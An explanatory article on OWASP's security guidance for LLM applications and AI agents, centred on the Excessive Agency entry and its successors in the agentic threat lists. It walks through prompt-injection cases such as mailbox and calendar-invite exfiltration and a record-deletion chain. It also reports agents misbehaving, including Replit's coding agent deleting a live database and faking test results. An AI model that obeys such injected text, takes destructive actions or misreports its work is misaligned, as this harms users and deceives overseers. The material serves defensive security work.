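# OWASP's agentic AI guidance and the "Excessive Agency" entry in its LLM Top 10

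## 2023 to 2024: the LLM Top 10 and its Excessive Agency entry

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community that publishes free software security guidance and tools, backed by a US non-profit, the OWASP Foundation. Since 2023 it has kept a ranked list of security risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2025 it added a separate list for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. The older list already had an entry called Excessive Agency, which covers systems that can do more than their task requires, such as a mail summariser that can also send mail. The entry was in the first draft of the LLM list, in July 2023, and had risen to third place by the 2026 edition, according to SC Media. Much of OWASP's later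 guidance on agents developed from this entry.

### How the LLM Top 10 began

OWASP's top tens are community-written lists of the most common security problems in a field, and the LLM Top 10 began as an imitation of the one for web applications. Steve Wilson, who leads the project, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that in the spring of 2023 he collected papers and blog posts on the weaknesses of language models and summarised them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list, asked it for a draft top ten in the same format, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP. The working group had more than 370 members by its July draft, about a month after it formed (OWASP, 2023). Version 1.0 came out on 1 August 2023 and the next full edition, named for 2025, on 18 November 2024.

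Each entry has a description, examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention. The entries are meant to run from most to least critical, but the order in the 2025 edition was based on brainstorming, practitioners' feedback and two rounds of community voting, so it reflects the contributors' judgement more than any count of incidents. OWASP (2024) described the list as an awareness document in its November 2024 newsletter, where Wilson wrote that the description is the most important part to get right because people first need to understand why they should worry. A product cannot pass or fail the LLM Top 10, and OWASP's detailed requirements are in a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard, to which several entries refer developers.

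### Tool calls and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text, so to let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of functions it may use, such as reading mail or querying a database. These functions are its tools, which OWASP called plugins in 2023 and extensions in 2025. When the model's output names a function and gives its arguments, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent repeats this loop many times, and each result shapes the next call. Ordinary code carries out every action, using the account and permissions the developer chose.

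Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intent. A user types a direct injection, as when a customer tells a support chatbot to ignore its instructions and look up private records. An indirect injection is contained in something the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the user may never see it. One of OWASP's early examples is a résumé with instructions to the model in size-one type, the same colour as the background.

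Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach a model as the same kind of text, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. In the release candidate for version 1.0, OWASP (2023) concluded that there was "no fully reliable way" to prevent the attack inside the model, and advised developers to put controls outside it. It compared a model under attack to a "confused deputy", a highly privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. In the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) said it was unclear whether foolproof prevention exists, and added that the harm from a successful injection depends largely on the business context and on how much agency the developer has given the model. Developers can therefore limit what a model is able to do when an injection succeeds, even if they cannot prevent every one.

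### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions after "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The definition does not require an attacker, since the trigger may be a hallucination, in which the model makes something up, perhaps because of a badly written but innocent prompt. The trigger may also be a prompt injection from a malicious user, a compromised extension that the model called earlier, or another agent that an attacker has compromised. OWASP traces the problem to one or more of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

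Excessive functionality means that the model can use functions its job does not need. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. The term also covers an extension that the team tried during development and forgot to disconnect, and a tool meant to run one shell command that can run any. The remedy is to give the model fewer and narrower tools. An application that has to write a file should get a file-writing function rather than a general shell command, which would let it do nearly anything on the machine.

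Excessive permissions are access rights that a tool's account has but the tool doesn't need. A tool that only needs to read data may log in to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A tool that serves one user may connect through a privileged account with access to everybody's files. OWASP recommends least privilege, the long-standing rule that a program gets only the access rights its task needs. A shopping assistant that recommends products needs only read access to the products table, and the database should enforce that limit. A tool working for a particular person should act under that person's identity, for instance through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application limited access to their accounts.

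Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions that nobody checks, such as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking. The control is human approval, so an application that writes social media posts for someone should ask before it publishes one.

OWASP adds a control that applies to all three causes. The systems that receive requests should check each one against policy and decide whether to allow it, which security engineers call complete mediation. OWASP's clearest example appeared in the July 2023 draft but was later removed. In it, a customer-service model can issue refunds, and its instructions cap them at one month's subscription. A customer uses direct prompt injection to make it refund 100 years of fees. OWASP's fix was to add a limit outside the model by enforcing the cap in the refund system's own interface, where persuading the model can't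 change it. The example was worth keeping because removing functions and permissions would not solve this problem, since the assistant needs both the refund function and permission to use it.

OWASP treats logging and rate limits differently from these controls. The July draft listed rate limits among the ways to prevent the problem, but in version 1.0, in the August 2023 text of *LLM08*, OWASP moved them, together with logging, under a separate heading for measures that only limit the damage. Neither measure removes any of the system's excess functions, permissions or freedom to act. A log records an action that the system has already allowed. A rate limit caps the number of harmful actions in a given period, which gives someone time to notice but doesn't stop the early ones.

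OWASP's core advice also appears in Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which recommends least privilege, narrow tools and human approval of high-impact operations.

### The mailbox assistant

OWASP's worked example is a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen an extension that can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing instructions. When the assistant fetches the message to summarise it, the model follows those instructions and makes tool calls that search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. To the mail server, these look like ordinary requests from the user's account.

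The theft depends on all three excesses, and removing any one of them breaks it:

- **Functionality.** If the extension can only read mail, the model may still produce a request to forward something, but there is no function to carry it out.
- **Permissions.** If the user has granted read-only access through OAuth, the send function exists and the mail server refuses the request.
- **Autonomy.** If the user must review every draft and press "send", the stolen material sits in a draft that the user never asked for.

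A read-only extension and read-only access are stronger fixes than user review, because ordinary code enforces them whatever the email contains. Review works only if the user reads the drafts, and someone who approves fifty a day may stop reading them. The assistant in the example can use both read-only fixes because it only needs to summarise mail. An assistant that answers mail needs the send function and permission to use it, so it has to rely mainly on review, the weakest of the three.

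### Neighbouring entries

None of these fixes stops the injection. The model still reads the attacker's text and may still write a false summary. Prompt injection is one way for a model to go wrong, while Excessive Agency allows the error to become a damaging action. Either can occur without the other. An injection can succeed against a chatbot with no tools, and an agent with too many tools can delete files after a hallucination. The advice for the two overlaps, since OWASP also recommends least privilege and human approval under prompt injection.

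Excessive Agency is harder to distinguish from improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a model's output to other components without checking it, for example by sending it directly to a system shell. Suppose the mail assistant now has read-only access but displays its summaries as web content. An injected instruction could make the model add an image whose address contains text from the inbox, and the browser would send that text to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. The text would leak without the assistant sending any mail, so the vulnerability is in the unchecked output.

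In the newsletter, Wilson distinguished Excessive Agency from output handling by saying it was more about "intentional design decisions", such as deciding to let HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, run the ship's life support. He put tricking a model into writing "sneaky code" under output handling. The distinction works for clear cases, but it is less clear in one of OWASP's own output-handling scenarios, where a user asks a chat feature for a database query that deletes every table. Using a database account without the right to delete tables would stop that just as well as checking the query. Wilson has said that such overlaps never bothered him because he did not intend the list as a "mutually exclusive taxonomy".

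### From LLM08 to LLM06

The 2023 release candidate already listed the three root causes of Excessive Agency, and OWASP carried them and their examples into the 2025 edition almost word for word. The 2025 entry differs from OWASP's earlier *LLM08* in other parts.

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Number | LLM08 | LLM06 |
| Usual word for tools | Plugins | Extensions |
| Outputs that lead to damage | Unexpected or ambiguous | Unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated |
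| Compromised software as a trigger | A malicious plugin | A malicious or compromised extension or peer agent |
| Human approval | For all actions | For high-impact actions |
| Mailbox attack | Sends spam from the user's account | Forwards sensitive mail to the attacker |
| Cleaning of inputs and outputs | Not among the controls | Added as a control |

The change to human approval matters most in practice. An agent that stops for permission at every step is of little use, and the 2023 text was already inconsistent, since its example of excessive autonomy mentioned only high-impact actions. Both editions suggest limiting the rate at which emails can be sent to reduce the damage. This suits spam, where the harm grows with the number of messages, but does much less against theft like the new mailbox attack, where one forwarded email may be all the attacker wants.

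The added control on cleaning inputs and outputs can be traced to *LLM07*, a separate entry on insecure plugin design in OWASP's 2023 list. That entry covered plugins that accept free text or raw database commands without checking them, and weak access control between plugins. The 2025 list has no such entry, and neither OWASP's press release nor the project leaders' letter explains why. Secure Code Warrior, a training company, reported only that OWASP had removed it, while the security vendor Pillar Security wrote that Excessive Agency now covers aspects of it.

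The texts partly support Pillar's account. The new control repeats the plugin entry's advice to follow the verification standard and to use the same kinds of automated security testing. Both 2023 entries already included least privilege, OAuth and manual confirmation. But Excessive Agency does not include the plugin entry's main requirement, that a tool should take separate, type-checked parameters instead of free text. The closest 2025 equivalent is the advice on parameterised database queries under improper output handling.

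Excessive Agency had been on the list for more than a year before the 2025 edition, but some summaries of that edition call it new. Invicti, a security company, puts it under "New in 2025", and NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a blog post by the company Aembit, also counts it among the new categories. OWASP (2024) said in its announcement that it had "expanded" the entry because of the growing use of agentic architectures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* correctly named vector and embedding weaknesses and system prompt leakage as the new entries. The 2023 version of Excessive Agency already allowed for an LLM "agent" that decides which functions to call, and its first example of excessive functionality was an agent whose document-reading plugin could also modify and delete files. In 2025 OWASP added a description of how agents call a model repeatedly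 and use earlier outputs to direct later calls, and it extended the triggers to systems of several agents.

The most forward-looking addition is the compromised peer agent. OWASP recognised that in a multi-agent system, an agent compromised by an attacker could send malicious instructions to another. It listed no control specifically for this trigger. Restricting tools and permissions still limits the harm the deceived agent can do, but none of the eight controls covers how an agent should verify another's identity or how far it should trust what the other sends.

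## February 2025: a threat taxonomy that starts where the LLM entries stop

Less than a month after the 2025 edition came out, OWASP set up a separate group for agents, the Agentic Security Initiative. OWASP (2024) announced the group on 15 December, writing that agents, with their planning, memory and reflection, "extend the scope of excessive agency", and promised a threat model for February. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) came out on 17 February. The first version listed fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists seventeen. Unlike the LLM Top 10, the taxonomy does not rank them.

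### What OWASP models and what it leaves out

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, 2025) describes an agent in terms of three capabilities: planning, memory and tools. In planning, the language model breaks a goal into steps, chooses the next one and may review its earlier results. Memory keeps information for one session or across many. Tools let the agent act, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. In a system of several agents, the agents also exchange messages, and a coordinating agent sometimes assigns the work.

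OWASP looks for threats in each of these parts. It leaves general risks to existing lists, including the LLM Top 10 and its own lists for web applications and APIs. It tells developers to cover those risks in their own threat models. The remaining threats are "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". OWASP doesn't sort them into those two groups, but under some threats it names a related LLM entry and explains what agents change.

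Manral, Huang and Sheriff dropped an entry on exploiting an agent's hallucinations from *Agentic AI Top10 Vulnerability*, a draft list by the security vendor Precize, because it partly overlapped with the LLM Top 10. OWASP credits Precize as one of its sources, but it kept a version of that threat as T5, arguing that an agent can store a false statement in memory, rely on it later and pass it to other agents.

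### The six questions

To find the threats that apply to a particular system, a developer works through six questions. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats:

1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? (T6, T7, T8)
2. Does it rely on stored memory? (T1, T5)
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations? (T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17)
4. Does the system use authentication to verify users, tools or services? (T9)
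5. Does it need people to reach its goals or work properly? (T10, T15)
6. Does it depend on several interacting agents? (T12, T13, T14)

The answer to the first and third questions is "yes" for every agent by definition, so every agent starts with nine threats. The other questions narrow the list more. If the mailbox assistant from the Excessive Agency entry works alone and keeps no memory, the second and sixth questions don't apply, and five threats can be set aside.

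The table shows all seventeen threats with the LLM entries, in the 2025 edition, that OWASP names in its detailed description of each.

| Threat | What happens | LLM entries named |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false information in an agent's memory | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning; LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets an agent to abuse tools it may use | LLM06 Excessive Agency; LLM03 Supply Chain; LLM08 |
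| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed or inherited permissions | LLM06 |
| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or paid services | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption |
| T5 Cascading hallucination | False output spreads through memory, tools or other agents | LLM09 Misinformation |
| T6 Goal manipulation | An attacker redirects an agent's plans or objectives | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
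| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | An agent pursues its goal by harmful or deceptive means | None |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor records prevent anyone from tracing an action | None |
| T9 Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a user or an agent | None |
| T10 Overwhelming human reviewers | Too many or too complex requests defeat human oversight | None |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | An attacker uses an agent to run malicious code | LLM01; LLM05 Improper Output Handling |
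| T12 Communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | LLM04; LLM08 |
| T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent works inside a larger system | LLM06 |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits trust and delegation between agents | None |
| T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses an agent to mislead the person who trusts it | None |
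| T16 Protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP | None |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | A harmful outside component becomes part of an agent | LLM03 |

Ten of the 17 threats have a reference to an LLM Top 10 entry. Excessive Agency appears three times, as does the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which concerns the databases that applications search for relevant text. No other entry appears more than twice.

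### Tool misuse, inherited permissions and rogue agents

OWASP defines tool misuse (T2) as tricking an agent into abusing its tools while it is "operating within authorized permissions", and considers the threat "partially covered" by Excessive Agency. One of its examples, an attack on an office copilot (an assistant connected to a user's email, files and calendar), shows what the older entry misses. An indirect prompt injection makes the copilot search the user's data for sensitive information, put it in a calendar invitation and send the invitation to the attacker. A developer who removed every unneeded function would still leave the copilot able to read mail and create events, and the attack does its damage by combining these two permitted actions.

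Memory and delegation make such attacks harder to contain. OWASP argues that ordinary LLM applications confine tool use to a session, whereas an agent can remember manipulated data and act on it in a later one. It can also hand part of a job to another agent that has different tools. OWASP recommends detecting chains of commands that get around security policies, but doesn't explain how to tell a harmful chain from a useful one. Its advice to require approval for financial, medical and administrative actions is more concrete, though a calendar invitation probably wouldn't fall into any of these categories.

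Some T2 scenarios don't need an agent. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. A chatbot with a single booking function could be manipulated the same way. As with the refund example in OWASP's 2023 draft, the simplest fix is a limit in the system that receives the request.

Privilege compromise (T3), which OWASP also calls partially covered, involves permissions that change while the agent is running. Under Excessive Agency, a developer removes any access rights a tool doesn't need for its task. But an agent may inherit rights from a user's session or take on a temporary role, so a review before launch can miss rights it gains later. In one scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. In another, the attacker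 moves from HR data to finance data through an agent that has access to both systems. OWASP's controls include elevated rights that expire automatically and a ban on passing rights between agents outside predefined workflows.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling* (Torkura, 2025), a slide deck on version 1.0, gives the confused deputy as an example of privilege compromise. OWASP had compared prompt injection to the confused deputy problem in 2023, and it discusses the problem in version 1.1 without listing it as a numbered threat. In OWASP's example, if an agent that can query a database doesn't check a user's credentials, it may run queries that the user could not run directly. OWASP recommends least privilege and checking that whoever submitted the prompt has the right to the requested action.

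That check works when the attacker is the user. It would not stop the mailbox attack, because the user is allowed to read and forward the mail, and the instruction comes from an outsider.

The third threat tied to Excessive Agency, rogue agents (T13), covers compromised peer agents, for which the LLM entry had no specific control. OWASP describes T13 as an adversarial use of Excessive Agency and adds that a rogue agent can stay in a workflow unnoticed. In one scenario, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent payment through several agents with lower privileges. Their fragmented approvals let the payment avoid a manual check, even though none of them needs broad powers.

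OWASP's controls for this include authenticating messages between agents, isolating a suspect agent and its memory, revoking its privileges and watching for it to return under another identity. Authentication can show which agent sent a message but not whether an attacker has corrupted that agent. OWASP acknowledges that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist" to prove a model's integrity, so it relies on controlled hosting, regular attack testing and monitoring.

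### Injected goals and poisoned memories

OWASP presents goal manipulation (T6) as an extension of prompt injection. Injected text that may spoil one answer in a chatbot can become part of an agent's plan and affect many later decisions. An attacker may add small sub-goals over time, so that the agent drifts from its task while appearing to reason normally. OWASP also describes an attack that traps the agent in endless self-analysis and stops it from acting.

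The extension is less convincing in OWASP's scenario in which an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and send unauthorised emails. The two LLM entries together already cover this, because it is a direct prompt injection against a system with an email tool.

The case for listing memory poisoning (T1) separately is clearer. OWASP contrasts it with the "static" data poisoning in the LLM list, such as tampering with the data used to train a model. An attacker can poison an agent's memory while the agent is in use, sometimes just by talking to it. In OWASP's example, someone repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records chartered flights as free and allows bookings without payment. If several agents share a memory, one false entry about refund policy can mislead them all.

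The remedies also differ, because blocking the original message is not enough once the agent has saved its contents. OWASP recommends separating users' sessions, recording the source of each memory, checking new entries before the agent saves them, and keeping snapshots so that operators can restore an earlier state.

The threats in the taxonomy can all be parts of the same attack. OWASP's worked threat model for the office copilot covers eleven threats, and the example attack for eight of them is an indirect prompt injection. The injection can poison the copilot's memory, redirect its goal, misuse a tool or give the user false bank details. In the T6 example, a user asks for an email summary and the copilot follows instructions hidden in the mail, which is almost the mailbox attack from the Excessive Agency entry. In the T7 example, the copilot sends data out by email while showing the user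 a normal summary. A security team that counted these as separate attacks would overestimate the number of ways an attacker can get in, although each effect may need its own control.

### The seven threats without an LLM reference

OWASP doesn't explain why seven threats have no LLM reference. Six of them concern trust or accountability among the people, agents and services around the model: missing records (T8), false identities (T9), overloaded reviewers (T10), misplaced trust between agents (T14), deceived users (T15) and insecure protocols (T16). A list focused on single applications has less reason to cover these.

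Two of them are also failures of measures that OWASP recommends under Excessive Agency. T10 is an attack on human approval, and adding approvals in response to Excessive Agency may make that attack easier. OWASP therefore suggests automating low-risk approvals and having people focus on high-impact ones. T8 covers systems whose logs are too poor to show what an agent did or why.

Misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) doesn't fit the pattern, and OWASP defines it inconsistently. In the summary table, it arises "without direct malicious input", for example when a trading agent breaks the rules to reach a profit target. The longer description starts with attackers who exploit prompt injection, which would justify a reference to LLM01.

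A missing reference is therefore weak evidence that a threat is new. Spoofing (T9) and repudiation (T8) are two of the six categories in STRIDE, a threat-modelling method much older than LLM agents. In September 2025, Patrick Farry wrote in InfoQ's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* that most of the original fifteen threats also exist in other LLM systems, such as chatbots, and singled out tool misuse as the major new one. OWASP's references partly support him, since nine of those fifteen threats have a reference to an LLM entry in version 1.1, but tool misuse is one of the nine.

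### Supply chain crosses the boundary

Version 1.0 did not list a threat for supply chains, meaning the outside models, data and software that go into a system. Torkura counted fifteen threats in April 2025, and *Agentic AI* (Tsukiji, 2025), a Japanese slide deck from July, summarised all of them. Neither supply chains nor protocols has its own entry in the deck.

Version 1.1 contradicts itself on supply-chain threats. In the introduction to the threat model, OWASP writes that agent frameworks worsen supply-chain risks but that "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability", because LLM03 already covers them. A few pages later it lists T17, supply chain compromise. The earlier statement is probably left over from when the taxonomy had fifteen threats. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, calls version 1.1 a "minor update" to bring the taxonomy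 into line with the new agentic list. That list has a supply-chain entry, which may be why OWASP added T17.

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers threats to training data, models and deployment platforms, including tampering with third-party models. OWASP treats agents separately because they also call tools by themselves, run for a long time and work with other agents, so one compromised component can cause a series of harmful actions. In the first scenario under T17, an attacker added a prompt to the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, telling it to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the update, which affected thousands of developers, but the prompt failed to run as intended.

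The second scenario doesn't belong under supply chain. Replit's coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts, none of which involves a compromised supplier. The incident is a much better example of Excessive Agency, because the agent acted on a hallucination and had the power to delete a live database. In the post announcing the synchronised update, Sotiropoulos and colleagues used the same incident to illustrate rogue agents and the Amazon case to illustrate tool misuse.

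The two additions also caused a numbering problem, because other work already relied on the original fifteen threats. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published in April, called the document "our master agentic threat taxonomy". In July, OWASP (2025) described three security products that used it alongside the LLM Top 10, including one that helps teams spot Excessive Agency by mapping an agent's tools. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, written for a layered threat-modelling method, keeps OWASP's T1 to T15 but uses T16 to T47 for an extended catalogue, so a citation of T16 or T17 is ambiguous unless it names the source document.

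## December 2025: the separate agentic list and how it divides the work

The taxonomy listed up to seventeen threats without ranking them by importance. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a shorter, ranked list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative. John Sotiropoulos chaired the work, and Keren Katz of the security company Tenable was co-lead.

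OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors in its press release, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of hundreds. Eleven outside experts sat on a review board, including Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, and staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Cisco. Several reviewers work for companies that build agents or sell security for them, so they know the problems first-hand but also have a commercial interest in how OWASP describes those problems.

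In *Agentic Security*, a slide deck from January, Sotiropoulos (2026) gave four aims for the list: to focus attention on ten risks, with examples and practical mitigations built on OWASP's earlier work; to base it on real incidents; to connect it to other standards, including the taxonomy and the LLM Top 10; and to develop it through a large public consultation. Steve Wilson said in the press release that the LLM Top 10 would remain a "core, regularly updated resource" and that OWASP would align the two lists.

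The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both lists with making research accessible, but calls them "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective" and too coarse about how attacks appear in practice. Cisco was presenting a larger framework of its own, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses, although one of its employees was on OWASP's review board.

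### The ten entries

The definitions below are condensed from Sotiropoulos's slides, which follow the release candidate, and from the wording that Chris Hughes, a review board member, quotes in his newsletter Resilient Cyber. Of the other two columns, one lists the threats in version 1.1 of the taxonomy that are closest in subject to each entry, and the other lists the LLM entries that OWASP names under those threats. This is not OWASP's official mapping.

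| Entry | Definition | Closest threats | LLM entries (2025) under those threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes an agent's objectives or decisions | T6 | LLM01 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, within its privileges | T2, T4 | LLM03, LLM06, LLM08, LLM10 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Inherited roles, delegation or stored credentials give an agent access it should not have | T3, T9, T14 | LLM06 |
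| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside tools, models, prompts or agents are malicious or compromised | T17 | LLM03 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code | T11 | LLM01, LLM05 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored or retrieved information distorts later decisions | T1 | LLM04, LLM08 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without proper authentication or checks | T12, T16 | LLM04, LLM08 |
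| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and grows | T5 | LLM09 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker or a bad design exploits a person's trust in an agent | T15 | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function and acts harmfully or deceptively | T7, T13 | LLM06 |

Goal hijack, supply chain, code execution and memory poisoning all have close counterparts in the LLM Top 10, though an agent can cause wider damage than a chatbot. Tool misuse and privilege abuse both derive from Excessive Agency.

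ASI07 is less similar to the LLM list than it looks in the table. LLM04 and LLM08 concern false or hostile content in training data and searchable stores, whereas ASI07 is mostly about a missing identity check. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description, and the other agents accept it and send it privileged instructions. A developer who followed the LLM entries could clean every data source and still have this problem.

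ASI08 is only loosely related to LLM09, Misinformation. In the example on the slides, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents trust the alert and shut down parts of the network. LLM09 covers the false alert, but the harm comes from the agents that acted on it. LLM09 is also the closest LLM entry to ASI09, since both involve people believing a credible falsehood. However, OWASP names no LLM entry under T15.

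Two threats, poor records (T8) and overloaded reviewers (T10), don't clearly fit any of the ten entries. Sotiropoulos's advice to log everything with its source partly addresses T8. Two LLM entries, Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) and System Prompt Leakage (LLM07), are missing from the last column. In the agentic list, leaked data is a possible result of several entries but has no entry of its own.

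The entries with the weakest links to the LLM Top 10 mostly matter when several agents work together. Sotiropoulos matches entries to eight kinds of deployment, and ASI08 is a priority only for the two multi-agent kinds. ASI07 is a priority for those two and for agents that rely on outside services. A team with one in-house agent can start with other entries. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for agent systems, shows a similar split. Its risk categories cover six of the ten agentic entries, including ASI02 and ASI03, and leave out ASI04, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10. This is only one project's selection, but three of the four omitted entries concern how agents affect one another.

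### Where Excessive Agency went

Security vendors disagree about which entry replaced Excessive Agency. Fidelis Security reports that OWASP frames ASI02 as the "agentic evolution" of Excessive Agency, while PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* uses the same phrase for ASI03. Both are partly right, because the older entry covered both what a system can do and whose authority it uses, and the new list covers them in separate entries.

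ASI02 took over most of the first. Hughes quotes OWASP's definition, which covers an agent that "operates within its authorized privileges" but uses a tool unsafely, for example by deleting valuable data or running up charges on an expensive service. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions says that excessive agency, the older entry, means the agent has too much capability, permission or autonomy, while tool misuse means it uses authorised tools for unintended purposes. Excessive Agency is therefore a fault in what the developer granted, while ASI02 also covers harm done with tools and permissions that the agent was right to have.

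The word "also" matters because "authorized" means only that the system allows the action, not that the developer was right to allow it. Hughes lists over-privileged tool access among OWASP's examples for ASI02, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) names over-privilege as one of its causes. Fidelis illustrates ASI02 with a support bot that should only look up orders but can issue refunds because its access token allows it, which is a plain case of excessive permissions. Conversely, SC Media explained Excessive Agency as an AI doing "exactly what it was allowed to do, but in ways no one intended", which would also work as a definition of ASI02.

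The question of authority moved to ASI03. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub token, a credential that lets it manage code repository settings. When the assistant hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer rights, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

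Both agents could pass a review for excessive permissions, because the assistant needs the token and nobody meant to give it to the coordinator. The fault arises when the credential moves between them, so OWASP recommends permissions that expire and apply to only one task, and a new authorisation for each action. Authorising each action is close to complete mediation, which was already among the controls for Excessive Agency. PointGuard AI adds a case that a single check at the start would miss, in which a workflow has permission when it begins but should no longer have it by the time it acts. ASI03 also lists the confused deputy as an example, which gives it a clearer place than it had in the taxonomy.

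Smaller parts of Excessive Agency are spread across ASI05, ASI08 and ASI09. The older entry's example of an agent whose shell tool can run any command now falls under ASI05 if someone gets the agent to run hostile code. The false network alert under ASI08 causes damage because agents take drastic steps that nobody checks, which is excessive autonomy. The usual remedy for that is human approval, and ASI09 covers cases where it fails. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant wrongly reports that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance worker who relies on the assistant for the facts approves the fraudulent payment.

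ASI10 is the least settled of the successors. Hughes quotes a definition limited to "malicious or compromised" agents, yet Sotiropoulos's example is the Replit database deletion, which involved no attacker. Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* reserves ASI10 for agents that drift without an attacker, while *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, includes agents that an adversary operates. Teams could therefore disagree about whether an incident belongs there. Excessive Agency avoids this problem because its definition applies regardless of why the model malfunctioned. Separating the agent from production data would have helped in any of these cases.

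### An agent told to "clean old items"

Sotiropoulos's main example for ASI02 is a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to treat valid records as old and start deleting them. The agent then uses its email tool, or a webhook (an automatic message to a web address), to send the summary and the affected data outside the organisation. It has permission for every step, and Sotiropoulos calls this an "in-policy chain". The slide doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the older entry would have covered it.

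**Functionality.** The agent's job requires a way to delete records. It may not need to send anything, because it could show the summary on the user's screen. In that case, the email tool and the webhook are excess functionality, and removing them stops the theft but not the deletion. If the job includes emailing a report to the records team, a tool that can only email that team would be enough.

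The cleaning tool is also a poor choice by the older standard, because it accepts open-ended commands. A function that deletes records from before a fixed date doesn't let the agent decide what "old" means. This works if age is all that matters, but not if the agent has to judge whether a customer file is still useful.

Least privilege can limit the agent's permissions to one set of records and, for example, keep it out of payroll. But any record in that set may eventually become old enough to delete, so the agent may legitimately need permission to delete any of them. Complete mediation works better here because the database can refuse to delete anything newer than the organisation's limit, whatever the agent has concluded. Again, this needs a rule that ordinary code can check.

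**Autonomy.** Deleting records is a high-impact action, so under the 2025 edition a person should approve it first. That would catch the attack if the reviewer recognised the valid records. But the reviewer may see only a long list of records that the agent has labelled as old, and the attacker changed that label. A reviewer who looked at the records themselves would be more likely to notice, though on a large clean-up this could take as long as doing the job by hand.

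The older controls therefore catch a careless version of this system but miss one in which the agent needs to judge records, delete them and send reports. Every permission in that version can be justified, and the harm comes from which records the agent picks and what it puts in the report. OWASP's advice for ASI02 includes sandboxes, approval for individual actions, and egress controls, which limit where a program can send data. Egress controls can stop the data from reaching the attacker even when the agent needs the email tool. Wrongful deletions are harder to prevent, and Sotiropoulos's more general advice to watch for unexpected tool use would probably reveal them only after some records were gone.

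### Least agency

The Agentic Top 10 introduced a rule called least agency. TechRepublic describes it as giving agents only the "minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". According to the security vendor ThreatLocker, OWASP uses the term to mean avoiding unnecessary autonomy, "particularly where agentic behavior adds no value".

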